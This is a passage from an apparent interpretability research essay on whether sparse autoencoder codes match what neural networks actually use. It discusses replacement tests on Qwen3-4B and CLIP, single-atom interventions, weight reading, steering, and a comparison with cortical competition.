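Even if a network uses a sparse code, that code may not be the one that minimizes squared error in the activations. Xiao and Wilson give the example of a readout layer that multiplies one direction by 100 and leaves another unchanged. If the activations have equal errors in both directions, the error in the first adds 10,000 times as much squared error to the readout's output as the error in the second.

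Tests on artificial data showed that SAEs learn different features from the scaled and unscaled coordinates, even though both contain the same information. On three language models, SAEs trained without the scaling reconstructed the unscaled activations better in all 18 settings, while SAEs trained with it reconstructed the model's output scores better in 17 of them. The best code therefore depends on how errors are weighted, and the activations alone do not show which errors matter to later layers.

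### Replacing activations with reconstructions

One way to test whether a code preserves what a network uses is to replace the activations with their reconstruction and measure how much worse the network's predictions get. Vompa ran this test on layer 18 of the language model Qwen3-4B and layer 5 of the vision model CLIP. Each SAE used up to 32 active latents. The table gives the increase in the network's loss, averaged over three training runs.

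| Encoder | Added loss, CLIP | Added loss, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, one pass | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| Iterative hard thresholding, 4 steps | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| Iterative hard thresholding, 8 steps | 0.023 | 0.125 |
| Iterative hard thresholding, 16 steps | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 0.020 | 0.041 |

All the iterative encoders did better than TopK on CLIP. On Qwen3-4B, matching pursuit cut the added loss by more than half, but 16 steps of iterative hard thresholding added more loss than a single pass. All five encoders explained about 99.9% of the variance in Qwen's activations, so this standard measure of reconstruction barely reflected the difference. Each encoder had learned its own dictionary, so the results do not isolate the effect of inference.

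A replacement test also cannot distinguish codes that give the same reconstruction. In the three-atom example, the network would produce the same output from (0, 0, 1) as from (0.6, 0.8, 0), although the two codes share no active atoms.

### Changing one feature at a time

We have to change the activations along individual atoms to tell these two codes apart. Suppose that later layers compute the strength of φ3 with a two-layer circuit, as min(x₁/0.6, x₂/0.8). For the input (0.6, 0.8), adding 0.1φ3 raises the circuit's output from 1 to 1.1, while adding 0.1φ1 leaves it at 1. A linear readout that computes x₁/0.6 rises in both cases, to 1.10 and 1.17. The pattern of responses shows whether the network uses φ3 as a unit.

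Researchers could test the argument for simple encoders directly by using one dictionary to encode each input twice, with the one-layer encoder and with iterative inference, and then looking for inputs on which the two codes differ. If the iterative code is closer to what the network uses, removing a feature found only in that code should change the output in a way that matches the feature's label, while removing a feature found only in the one-layer code should have no such specific effect.

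The test would need a control for overlap. Subtracting φ3 at strength 1 also lowers the raw match of φ2 by 0.8, so a change in the output could come from that drop. Equal-sized changes along the overlapping atoms would help rule this out.

None of the studies of iterative encoders described so far makes this comparison. BeFOND's higher RAVEL scores come from interventions, but its dictionary also differs from the SAEs' dictionaries. Sun and colleagues intervene on Pythia-160M, but they do not single out the features that only stronger inference finds.

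Other evidence is less direct. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on sparse codes for Pythia-70M and on its raw activations. Accuracy was 92.38% with codes from dictionary learning with FISTA, and 92.21% with both SAE codes and raw activations. The classifiers are separate from the network, so their accuracy shows what information a code contains, not what the network does with it.

When O'Neill and colleagues generated descriptions of latents in GPT-2, they included each atom's direct effect on the output words. They scored the descriptions only on whether they predicted when the latents were active. Vafaii and colleagues used artificial data with known features but no later layers to use them.

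### Reading weights and steering

The network's weights are another source of evidence. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) predicts a latent's role from weights and checks the predictions by intervention. For example, it compares a latent's encoder direction with the model's token embeddings to predict which tokens activate the latent. A purely iterative method has no separate encoder direction, so researchers would have to examine how later neurons respond to its atoms.

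The similarity between an atom and a neuron's input weights does not reliably show whether the neuron detects that atom's feature. The row (−1.33, 1), which detects φ2 and ignores φ3, has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with φ2. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which every feature is linearly accessible even though its direction is almost perpendicular to its probe.

Steering can also mislead, because its success is evidence for an SAE's atom but doesn't show that the encoder correctly reports when the feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examined pairs of features with opposite directions. The SAE's atoms matched these features perfectly and had strong effects when used for steering, but its latents could not be used to monitor the features.

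### The contrast with cortex

In the cortical model, the units of the code are cells, so researchers can look for competition directly. They can stimulate one cell and record whether its neighbors become less active, as Chettih and Harvey did, although noise makes the effect hard to measure in individual pairs of cells.

Artificial networks are far easier to experiment on than brains. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* notes that researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test any input. But the latents of an iterative solver are not neurons in the network, and they compete in the analyst's software. Recording the network cannot reveal that competition unless the network performs a similar computation. Researchers can still test whether later layers respond to the features that the competition selects.
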